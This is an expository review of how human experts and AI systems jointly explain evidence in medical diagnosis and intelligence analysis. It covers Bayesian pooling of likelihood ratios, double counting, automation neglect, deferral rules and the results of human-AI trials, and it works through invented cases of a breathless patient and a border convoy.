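# Explanations Built Jointly by Experts and AI in Intelligence Analysis and Medical Diagnosis

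## What a joint explanation is, and how analysts and clinicians reason

Intelligence analysis and medical diagnosis both consist largely of explaining evidence. An analyst tries to work out what a foreign government or armed group is doing from reports, images and intercepted messages, and a clinician tries to work out what is wrong with a patient from symptoms, examination findings and test results. The evidence is rarely enough to deduce the answer, so the expert looks for the hypothesis, or candidate explanation, that accounts for it better than the alternatives do. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. AI systems now do part of this work by reading scans, searching archives, proposing hypotheses and writing out reasons.

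A joint explanation is an account of why a conclusion holds, with content from both a human expert and an AI system. Some authors call such an account co-constructed. Content means anything that bears on the conclusion, such as a piece of evidence, another hypothesis, an objection or a reason to doubt a source. As a rough test, if removing everything one side contributed would leave the reasons for the conclusion unchanged, the explanation is not joint.

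Two invented cases illustrate the definition. In the first, a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with a slight fever and swollen ankles, a week after a long flight. She may have pneumonia (an infection of the lung), heart failure (the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs) or a clot in an artery of the lung. An AI system reads her chest X-ray and ranks pneumonia first because of a hazy patch low in the right lung. The woman's daughter tells the clinician that her mother stopped taking her heart tablets ten days ago.

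In the other case, satellite images show about eighty military vehicles halted thirty kilometres from a border. The column may be there for an exercise, for coercion (a show of force meant to extract a concession) or for an attack. An AI system compares the images with images from earlier years, finds a similar column each autumn and ranks an exercise as the most likely explanation. The analyst knows that the only human source who confirms the exercise has passed on planted stories before.

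Suppose the clinician and the system conclude that the patient has heart failure, probably brought on by the missed tablets. They think the patch may be fluid, but they can't rule out pneumonia because of the fever. This is a joint explanation because it would lose one of its reasons if either side's contribution were removed.

A joint explanation differs from a model explaining its own output to a passive user. A system that highlights a patch on an X-ray shows the clinician why it ranked pneumonia first, which is a different question from why the patient is breathless, and the clinician has added nothing to the explanation. An expert signing off a machine's answer does not produce a joint explanation either. A clinician who reads "pneumonia, 82 per cent" and clicks "accept" has made a decision and taken responsibility for it, but every reason on file came from the machine, and the signature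 suggests a check that may not have happened.

### Explaining as a dialogue

In ordinary conversation, people often discover what they need explained only as they talk, and a good answer can raise new questions. Research on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people, has mostly treated explanation as the transfer of information from the system to a user who lacks it. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, reject this view, arguing that it treats the recipient as passive and the thing to be explained as fixed before the conversation starts.

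In their account, monitoring and scaffolding keep such an exchange on course. In monitoring, each partner watches the other for signs of understanding or confusion. In scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children with tasks, a partner gives the help that the other needs for the next step and withdraws it later. In their formal sketch, the recipient has some understanding at time *t*, $C_{EE}[t]$. The explainer cannot observe it and has to infer an estimate of it, $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$, from what the recipient says and does. The explainer also has a goal, $G_{ER}[t]$, which is what the recipient ought to understand, and at each turn acts on the difference between the goal and the estimate. The goal has a time index because it too can change. They leave open how a machine should compute the difference.

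The supporting evidence comes from conversations between people. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, though the task was not explanatory. The framework of Rohlfing and colleagues also starts with an explainer who knows more than the recipient, which only partly fits expert work. With the breathless patient and with the convoy, nobody knows the answer, and the expert and the system have to take turns as explainer because each has something the other lacks.

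*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) examined medical conversations without AI, as well as lay people discussing an AI system's assessments. It found that people often explain a judgement with an argument that leaves out one or more premises. For example, "Her ankles are swollen, so I think it's the heart" omits the premise that a failing heart lets fluid collect in the legs. A colleague supplies that premise without noticing. But ankles also swell for other reasons, such as a long flight, and a partner cannot easily correct a premise that nobody has stated.

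*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of dialogue into a four-step procedure: explain, feedback, update, govern. The system first explains its output, for instance by showing which inputs affected it most or what change would have produced a different one. The user challenges the explanation, perhaps by asking why the diagnosis isn't heart failure. The system responds with further evidence, a statement of its uncertainty or a referral to a human reviewer, and the original output stays in a log. The institution sets audit rules and decides what people in each role can see, even where nobody can inspect the model's inner workings.

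Feedback in this scheme changes how the system explains and where it sends disputed cases. It should not move the conclusion towards the user's preference, because of the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards the view its user has expressed. *Co-Explainers* is a position paper and reports no experiment, and its rule seems too strict for diagnosis if taken literally. When the clinician reports the missed tablets, the probability of heart failure ought to rise, because the report is new evidence. The probability ought to stay the same if the clinician merely repeats, more firmly, that this looks like heart failure. This distinction is hard to apply, since an expert's hunch sometimes rests on something seen but not yet put into words.

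A system built for dialogue may not produce one. In *Can AI explain AI?*, Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) put a small simulation and a chatbot side by side on a web page. In the simulation, cartoon cats learned over generations to dodge falling hot dogs. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had access to the simulation's source code, and was instructed to explain the simulation. The researchers filmed 77 participants in 29 sessions as they tried to work out what was going on, with ten to twenty minutes to do so.

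One pair built a careful testing routine on the belief that the reset button locked in their chosen settings, but it actually restored the defaults. The chatbot had access to the code, but it responded only to questions, and a typed question usually took 10 to 30 seconds to answer. A married couple asked the chatbot who it wanted to win. It replied that as an AI it had no preferences, and added that an AI controlled the cats. The wife read out only the second part and concluded that the AI was playing for the cats.

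Klowait and colleagues conclude that such a system works as an explainer only when its users engage with it as a partner. The participants were not experts at work, the simulation was simplified, and the published analysis is a close reading of three excerpts, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often. Still, the study is a reason to examine what clinicians and analysts do with a system before concluding that it contributed to their explanation.

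### How analysts and clinicians reach a conclusion

The standard description of analysts' work comes from Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, then at the Palo Alto Research Center. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, count it among the most influential models in training and practice. The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it and collects what looks relevant into evidence files. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst draws inferences from those files and builds the hypothesis that best fits them.

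*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), a report that includes an interview study of ten analysts, stresses that analysts move back and forth between the loops. They work upwards from data to theory and downwards from a theory to the data that would test it, and they often return to earlier steps. For example, an analyst who begins to suspect an attack goes back to the images of the convoy to look for fuel trucks and field hospitals that seemed unimportant the day before. Pirolli also gives understanding a health problem as an example of this kind of task.

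Toniolo and colleagues, who designed an analysis tool with professional analysts, point out that software helps with gathering data and with weighing hypotheses once someone has listed them. The step in between, forming a hypothesis, happens mostly in the analyst's head. An AI system cannot add to reasoning that nobody has written down or spoken, so analysts building a joint explanation need to set out more of their thinking than they are used to.

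Clinicians work with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings. They order it by probability and by the danger of missing a condition, so a lung clot stays on a breathless patient's list even if it looks unlikely. They then use questions and tests to separate the candidates, which can happen very fast. In an imaginary stroke case in *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025), a man with sudden weakness on his right side arrives at the hospital at 08:40. Scans show no bleeding, a blocked artery and a large area of brain tissue that doctors may still save, and by 09:15 he is ready for the procedure that removes the clot.

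Intelligence training has borrowed from medicine. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that uses a table to compare each piece of evidence with several hypotheses. Marrin recounts in *Intelligence Analysis* that Heuer took the method's notion of diagnostic evidence from the medical literature. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps distinguish one hypothesis from another. Breathlessness doesn't help distinguish the patient's three conditions, since all of them cause it, but fever favours pneumonia over heart failure.

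The most serious difference between the fields is whether, and how soon, experts learn if they were right. A laboratory culture, a further scan or the response to treatment will often show within hours or days what the illness was, although an emergency physician who hands a patient on may never find out. An analyst may wait years or never get an answer. If the convoy turns round after the neighbouring state reinforces its border, the warning may have prevented an attack, or none may have been planned. *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a National Research Council chapter on American intelligence work, argues that lasting improvement depends on systematic procedures for assessing performance and giving feedback. Such procedures are hard to set up where outcomes stay unclear. Overstatement can also go uncorrected. Toniolo and colleagues recall the British government's 2003 statements on Iraqi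 weapons, of which the official inquiry later asked whether they "conveyed more certainty and knowledge than was justified".

Analysts also have to contend with deception far more than clinicians do. Patients forget to mention a drug or play down their drinking, but their diseases are not staged to mislead a test. In intelligence work "deception is the rule", a phrase used in Pirolli's report, and much of what human sources pass on is second-hand even when it is honest. An adversary who guesses that analysts compare each column with those of earlier autumns can choose to move in autumn.

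In both fields, experts know things that never reach the model. A clinician sees the patient's colour and hears what the patient's daughter says. Räz and colleagues add that medical decisions depend on non-verbal cues and unstated social facts, for example when a new resident has noticed something important but is too intimidated to say so. An analyst may know a source's track record or hold material that secrecy rules bar from the system. The same rules can keep two analysts on one case from reading the same reports. Findings about how clinicians react to a machine's advice may still apply fairly well to analysts, who are also experts judging under time pressure, but findings that depend on known outcomes or on inputs free of deliberate deception will apply poorly.

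### What the system outputs, and how to score the result

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability, say 0.82 for pneumonia. Some also produce a heat map that colours the region that most influenced that number. According to Räz and colleagues, the stroke systems in use in 2025 only highlight the affected part of the brain. In a joint explanation with a classifier, the system therefore provides a number and a location, and the clinician provides all the argument.

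A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to produce and analyse language, and often images. It can write that the fever and the patch favour pneumonia, then revise its ranking when told about the tablets. This makes it a far more capable contributor than a classifier that gives only a number. But unlike a bare number, the reasons it writes may sound plausible without being faithful, meaning that they may not report what actually produced its answer. An experiment with a classifier is therefore weak evidence about LLMs, even when both read the same X-rays.

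Räz and colleagues argue that genuine dialogue requires more than fluent replies. Each partner must form a picture of the other and adapt to it, pursue goals, and be able to refer back to earlier turns. In mid-2025 they judged that LLMs met only the last condition, and only partly. Their judgment about pursuing goals is now out of date, since models work as agents that keep notes and carry out long tasks. It is harder to say how well a model represents the particular clinician it is working with.

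Researchers score the work of experts and models on several measures, including accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the conclusion is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgement is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 70 per cent probability of pneumonia should have it. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 30 per cent of the breathless patients in a department have pneumonia, a model that outputs 30 per cent for each of them is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the patients who have pneumonia from those who do not.

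Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires separate counts for these two kinds of cases, because a clinician who always accepts the model's answer gets every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong. Complementarity means that expert and model together do better than either alone, which is demanding. Suppose that over 100 patients the clinician alone is right in 80, the model alone is right in 85, and both are wrong in 5. Then both are right in 70, and exactly one is right in the remaining 25. If the pair always sided with whichever was right, they would reach 95. If they tossed a coin for each of those 25 patients, they would average 82.5, which is better than the clinician but worse than the model. To beat the model, they must settle at least 16 of the 25 correctly, and explanations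 are meant to help them do so.

These measures don't cover the reasons for an answer, so a pair that correctly names heart failure but gets its cause wrong still counts as a success. They also all require knowing the right answer. A hospital can usually find it for enough patients to fill in the counts. An intelligence service can check its calibration over many forecasts whose outcomes became clear, but it may never learn whether the analyst was right to override the model on the convoy.

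## Combining an expert's estimate with a model's

The simplest thing an expert and a model can produce together is one probability, such as the chance that the breathless patient has pneumonia. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is the right way to calculate it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, or one patient with pneumonia for every nine without it.

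Suppose those are the odds for women like her before anyone examines them. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 60 per cent of such patients with pneumonia have a fever, against 15 per cent of those without pneumonia, a fever has a likelihood ratio of 4. Let the model's finding, the hazy patch on the X-ray, have a ratio of 6. Then

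$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_{\text{expert}} \times LR_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 6 = \frac{24}{9}$$

Odds of 24 to 9 are a probability of about 73 per cent.

### Double counting

This multiplication is valid only if the fever and the patch are conditionally independent. That is, among patients with pneumonia, those with a fever are just as likely to show the patch as those without one, and the same is true among patients without pneumonia.

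If the clinician's ratio of 4 instead comes from noticing the same patch on the X-ray, the model's finding already contains everything the clinician saw. The correct odds are then 1/9 × 6, or 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40 per cent. A team that also multiplied by 4 would count the patch twice and report 73 per cent.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The ratio that belongs in the formula is the one that the expert's evidence $E$ has for someone who already holds the model's finding $M$:

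$$LR_{\text{expert} \mid \text{model}} = \frac{P(E \mid H, M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H, M)}$$

It equals 4 if the evidence is independent of the model's finding and 1 if the finding already includes that evidence. If it equals 2, the patient's probability of pneumonia would be 57 per cent. An expert's input is therefore valuable to the extent that it rests on information the model did not have, so a mediocre diagnostician who has talked to the patient's daughter can add more than an excellent one who has seen only the X-ray.

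Averaging the two probabilities, a common shortcut, gives the wrong answer in both versions of the case. The clinician alone would arrive at 31 per cent and the model at 40, so the average is about 35 per cent, which is lower than the model's figure even though all the evidence points towards pneumonia. Averaging is suitable when both estimates are based on the same evidence and each contains some random error.

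Double counting is probably harder to spot in intelligence work. If a model finds three news reports of an exercise near the border, and all three go back to a human source the analyst already distrusts, the four apparent confirmations are really one weak piece of evidence. Deception also changes the likelihood ratios. If an adversary makes an attack look like the autumn exercise, the resemblance is almost as likely under an attack as under an exercise, so its ratio falls towards 1 however closely the images match.

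Combining advice from models with a common origin can count the same information more than once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave crowdworkers advice from panels of one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. The advisers were simple classifiers trained on the same 500 cases, and each was right 70 per cent of the time. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser and larger ones brought no further gain, but strong agreement within a panel led people to rely too much on its advice.

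### How radiologists weigh a model's probability

If experts correctly combined a model's estimate with their own, seeing the model's estimate could only help, since they could always give it no weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether experts do this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; earlier version 2023), using an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The model was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that uses only the X-ray.

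The radiologists estimated the probability of disease in chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They used the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the model's probabilities, the X-ray with the clinical history, or all three. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists assessed every patient, and a condition counted as present if their probability estimates averaged above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel.

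The model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates towards the model's but did not improve their accuracy on average. It improved accuracy when the model's predictions were confident and reduced it when its predictions were uncertain. It also improved accuracy for radiologists who were uncertain and reduced it for those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the model lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on the X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

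To find out what went wrong, they fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

$$\log(\text{reported odds}) = b \cdot \log(LR_{\text{model}}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds from the radiologist's own information})$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and uses a ratio for the model that accounts for any overlap with their own information. If $b$ is larger than $d$, the person shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, the person shows what Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists showed automation neglect. They also treated the model's reading as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

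The two mistakes partly cancel out. Take a clinician who gives the model half its proper weight ($b = 0.5$, $d = 1$) and assumes independence. The clinician's own odds are 4 to 9, and the model's ratio shrinks from 6 to its square root, about 2.45, so the answer is 52 per cent. That is below the right answer of 73 per cent if the clinician's evidence was the fever, and above the right answer of 40 per cent if it was the same patch. Simply telling clinicians to trust the model more would improve the estimate in the fever case and worsen it in the patch case.

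In the mathematical analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, underweighting a model's output never makes it harmful on its own, but neglecting the overlap can. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows that, under correlation neglect, an informative AI signal can make human decisions strictly worse. Automation neglect also appears in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Analysts usually receive advice in words, so this finding may well apply to them, though nobody seems to have repeated the radiology experiment in an intelligence service.

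### Pooling by formula

If experts combine the numbers badly, a formula can do it for them. The expert records a judgement before seeing the model's output, which also keeps the output from overriding what the expert knows. But a formula needs more than a yes or no from each. Suppose the earlier clinician and model, right in 80 and 85 of 100 patients, give only yes-or-no answers and err equally often in either direction. The clinician's answer then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and the model's has one of 85/15, or about 5.7. If about half the patients have pneumonia, the best formula follows the model whenever the two disagree, so the clinician's answer never changes the result.

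The clinician's answer starts to matter once the formula takes account of how sure the model is about the particular patient. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use the model's probability for each possible answer together with the person's bare answer. From past cases they build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true condition. They then multiply:

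$$P(y \mid h, m) \propto P(h \mid y) \times m_y$$

Here $y$ is a possible condition, $h$ the person's answer and $m_y$ the model's probability for that condition. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 55 per cent and the clinician above says no, the combined probability is about 23 per cent, which favours the clinician's answer. If the model gives 95 per cent, the combined probability is about 83 per cent, which favours the model's. In tests on everyday images, the combination was consistently more accurate than either the person or the model alone, and about ten labelled examples were enough to set it up. Intelligence services have few past cases with known outcomes, so needing so few examples could help them, but only if those examples resemble the new case.

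This method assumes that the person's answers are independent of the model's, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimates the dependence instead. In its statistical model, the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every possible label. These scores are higher on average for the correct label, and the person's can be correlated with the AI's. A person's rating of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence corresponds to a range of the hidden score. The program learns these relations from images with known labels, then uses the answers and confidence ratings for a new image to infer its most likely label.

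One study combined people's and classifiers' answers on 4,800 distorted pictures of things such as chairs, bears and boats, using 145 participants and five image classifiers. The correlation between a person's scores and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. Because people and classifiers made different mistakes, a classifier that was less accurate than a person could still improve that person's answers more than a second person did. For the most distorted pictures, a formula that used only the two labels was right 63.6 per cent of the time. Adding both sides' confidence and a correction for each side's typical errors raised this to 74.8 per cent.

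Steyvers and colleagues departed from the usual test of complementarity by requiring a mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. It did so only within a fairly narrow range where people and classifiers were about equally accurate. That range would have been limited even if their errors had been wholly uncorrelated. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) uses a simpler regression that weights each member's answer by its stated confidence. On two forecasting benchmarks, teams of people and LLMs beat either people or LLMs alone. The method depends on calibration, because a confidently wrong member pulls the result in the wrong direction.

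Real diagnosis has thousands of possible answers, too many for anyone to fill in a confusion matrix. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead pooled ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and LLMs. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physicians' lists from an online platform for doctors, and gave the same cases to five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A program matched synonyms to a standard medical vocabulary so that different names for the same diagnosis counted as one.

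A diagnosis at rank $r$ on a list earns $1/r$ points, multiplied by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. Suppose the weights are equal, the clinician lists heart failure and then pneumonia for the breathless patient, and the LLM lists pneumonia, a lung clot and then heart failure. Pneumonia scores 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 and heart failure scores 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so the joint list puts pneumonia first.

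Together the five LLMs outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians, but adding a single physician to an LLM still improved its accuracy. Each LLM omitted the correct diagnosis from its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases. When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they tended to give different wrong answers, so correct diagnoses accumulated points while the points for wrong ones were spread out.

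The physicians never saw the LLMs' lists, so the study measures only the effect of combining their separate answers with a formula. Zöller and colleagues consider their gains an upper bound for ordinary practice because the platform's editors favour instructive cases over routine ones. The LLMs are also two or more generations old. Newer models will omit fewer correct diagnoses, and it is unknown how many of those omissions physicians would catch.

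### Sending each case to one side

An alternative to pooling is to assign each case to either a person or the model. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. An algorithm learns from past cases with known answers which kinds of case people get right more often than the model, and it passes new cases of those kinds to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out such a rule for their radiologists. For each model output $s$, the rule picks the option $\tau$ with the lowest total cost:

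$$m \cdot V_\tau(s) + C_\tau$$

A case can go to the model alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the model's output. $V_\tau(s)$ is the expected loss from wrong decisions, in units of one missed diagnosis, $m$ is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars, and $C_\tau$ is the cost of the radiologist's time. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would never need to work without the model, because extra information could do no harm. Given the mistakes real radiologists made, under the best rule most cases went to either the model alone or the radiologist alone. This result was calculated from experimental data, and the study did not test the rule in a hospital.

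Pranav Rajpurkar, one of its co-authors, has since argued in an editorial with the physician-scientist Eric Topol that radiologists and AI should have separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their proposals, in which the model handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

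Deferral produces no joint explanation for most cases, because only one side contributes to each. For the patient with the fever and the patch, a deferral rule would give an estimate of 31 or 40 per cent, never 73, because nobody puts the two findings together. Clinicians who hand over the routine cases may also lose skill at them. In intelligence work, an adversary who knew that routine-looking columns go to the machine alone would have a good reason to make its columns look routine.

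### When the expert still adds accuracy

Most experiments compare experts who have AI with experts who don't. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when the AI is more accurate than the people using it, they can do better in this comparison simply by always accepting its advice. That raises the question of why people are involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

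Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared human-AI teams with people and AI systems working alone. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 effect sizes, mostly from experiments with older kinds of AI. They expressed results as $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

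Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, they found the same pattern: teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the tasks ranged far beyond diagnosis. Teams did better when people and AI handled different sub-tasks, but this finding was exploratory and may reflect something else about those experiments.

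Comparing a team of clinician and model with the better of the two sets a severe standard, because which one is better is known only after the results are in. A hospital has to choose between them beforehand and may choose wrongly. But this defence of the team fails where the model is reliably better, as it increasingly is, because the hospital can then simply choose the model.

The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual resources, and half of the physicians could also use GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval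 from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

This trial is more relevant to joint explanations than most because of how it was scored. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, another review, reports that graders assessed the findings for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps, as well as the diagnosis itself. The physicians could have got better reasons from GPT-4, but their answers mostly did not include them. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these possibilities. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial is evidence of how physicians used a chatbot in its early days.

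Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin lesions and two on colonoscopy. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with a "hybrid confirmation tree". In the tree, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

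When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, that person switched only 34 per cent of the time, while in the tree, a second person brought in to break the tie sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the error in only 47 per cent of cases. The tree's gains outweighed its losses because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The tree also required more labour, since between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed the second person.

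The odds form shows how accurate the model can be before such an arrangement does worse than the model alone. If two clinicians are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their combined likelihood ratio when they agree is 4 × 4 = 16. They should therefore outvote the model only if the odds that it is right are below 16 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 94 per cent. The tree would be right in 91 per cent of cases with a model that is right in 85 per cent, but in only 95 per cent with a model that is right in 97 per cent.

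Past that point, experts add accuracy only on cases where they have something the model lacks or where the model is weak. Rare diseases may not be such cases. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed diseases of varying rarity with and without an AI agent. For the rarest diseases, with an incidence below 0.001 per cent, unaided accuracy differed widely between groups of physicians, but with the agent every group scored between 46.67 and 50 per cent. This convergence suggests that the agent determined the result more than the physicians' own knowledge did.

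### Forecasts and intelligence questions

There is little evidence on analysts. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, expect AI models to combine satellite images, phone-location traces, social media records and documents in one system that can answer strategic questions. They ran what they call a preliminary uplift study of these capabilities. Such a study normally measures how much better people do with a system than without it, so even a clear result would not show whether an analyst improves on what the system does alone, which is the harder question and the one that matters for staffing an intelligence service.

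Forecasting tournaments come closer, because they score people and AI on the same questions about world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches its professional forecasters against AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

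Although the two teams performed about equally well, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. Using more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08 points against the professionals, far worse than the best ten bots did. In the medical study by Zöller and colleagues, however, even the weakest LLM generally helped a little, perhaps because the formula weighted it according to its record.

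Neither comparison includes a mixed team. If professionals and bots are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that pooling their forecasts should beat either group alone, but that remains a prediction. The questions were also easier than an analyst's, because the answers came within months and no adversary was planting evidence to mislead the forecasters. According to Metaculus, the spring round had 297 scored questions about events that would resolve between January and May.

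### The reasons behind the number

A pooled probability leaves out the reasons behind it, which people need in order to act. The ranked lists for the breathless patient put pneumonia first, with heart failure close behind. The scores don't record that the clinician suspected heart failure because the patient had stopped taking her tablets. A colleague on the next shift who sees only the lists may start antibiotics and never restart the tablets. Two contributors can also reach the same number for contradictory reasons, and the pooled figure will look like agreement.

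People can also correct an estimate when they know the reasons behind it. If a nurse finds that the thermometer was faulty, the clinician can divide the odds of 24 to 9 by the fever's ratio of 4 and return to 6 to 9. Similarly, an analyst who learns that a source invented the exercise can remove that source's ratio from the estimate for the convoy, provided somebody recorded that the estimate included it.

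## Independent judgements merged into one account

The reasons are kept if the expert and the model each write a full assessment and a further text compares the two. In the case of the breathless patient, the clinician first writes down a judgement without seeing the model's output. The clinician ranks heart failure first and pneumonia second, mainly because of the missed tablets. The model assesses the same case file without the clinician's note. It ranks pneumonia first, then a lung clot, then heart failure, and cites the hazy patch and the long flight. The clinician then reads the model's assessment. Finally, a colleague or an LLM writes a merged account that lists every hypothesis, who proposed it, the evidence for and against it, and the points of disagreement.

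Having the expert record a judgement before seeing the model's protects the information that only the expert has. A clinician who reads the model's answer, "pneumonia," before writing anything may give the tablets too little weight, and nobody could later tell that this had happened. Keeping the clinician's note out of the model's input protects the model's contribution in the same way. Sharing the two judgements afterwards makes it possible to find factual mistakes in either one.

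Listing the disagreements keeps smooth wording from hiding them. A summary such as "probable pneumonia with a cardiac component" would omit the lung clot and conceal that the two assessments put different conditions first, even though it would sound like a fair compromise. The list includes the clot as a hypothesis that only the model raised, because of the flight, and somebody has to rule it out. Naming who contributed each point also helps later readers avoid counting the same point twice.

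### The trial by Everett and colleagues

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of this workflow in a randomised trial. Without retraining GPT-4, they instructed it to analyse the case independently and then produce a table showing each candidate diagnosis, its source (the clinician, the AI or both) and a short critique. Clinicians could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

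Seventy American physicians took part, nearly all in internal medicine. Thirty-nine were residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 were attendings, who have finished it. Each had an hour to work through up to six of the unpublished written cases, based on real patients, that Goh and colleagues had used.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first arm pasted in the case and saw the model's analysis before answering, and they could ask for the merged table. The 43 in the human-first arm first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, saw its analysis and the merged table, and kept or revised their answers. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which arm they came from, using the same scheme as in the earlier trial, which covers the reasons as well as the diagnosis.

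| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arms scored higher than conventional resources, human-first by 6.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and AI-first by 9.9 (4.7 to 15). The difference between the arms was 3 points (−1.7 to 7.6), so it is unclear from this trial which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher than the human-first arm. There was no evidence of complementarity, since neither arm did better than the AI alone.

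The 75 per cent baseline comes from the answers the human-first clinicians gave before they saw the model's output. Their rise to 82 per cent is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and a second look at the case might have raised their scores a little even without the model. No group used the model without the merged table, so the table's contribution is unknown. The model failed to produce the table in a tenth of the human-first cases.

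Everett and colleagues credit the gains to tailoring the model for collaboration, because physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had gained almost nothing in the earlier trial. But the two trials had different volunteers, and 32 per cent of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in this one. Experience may therefore account for some of the difference in gains.

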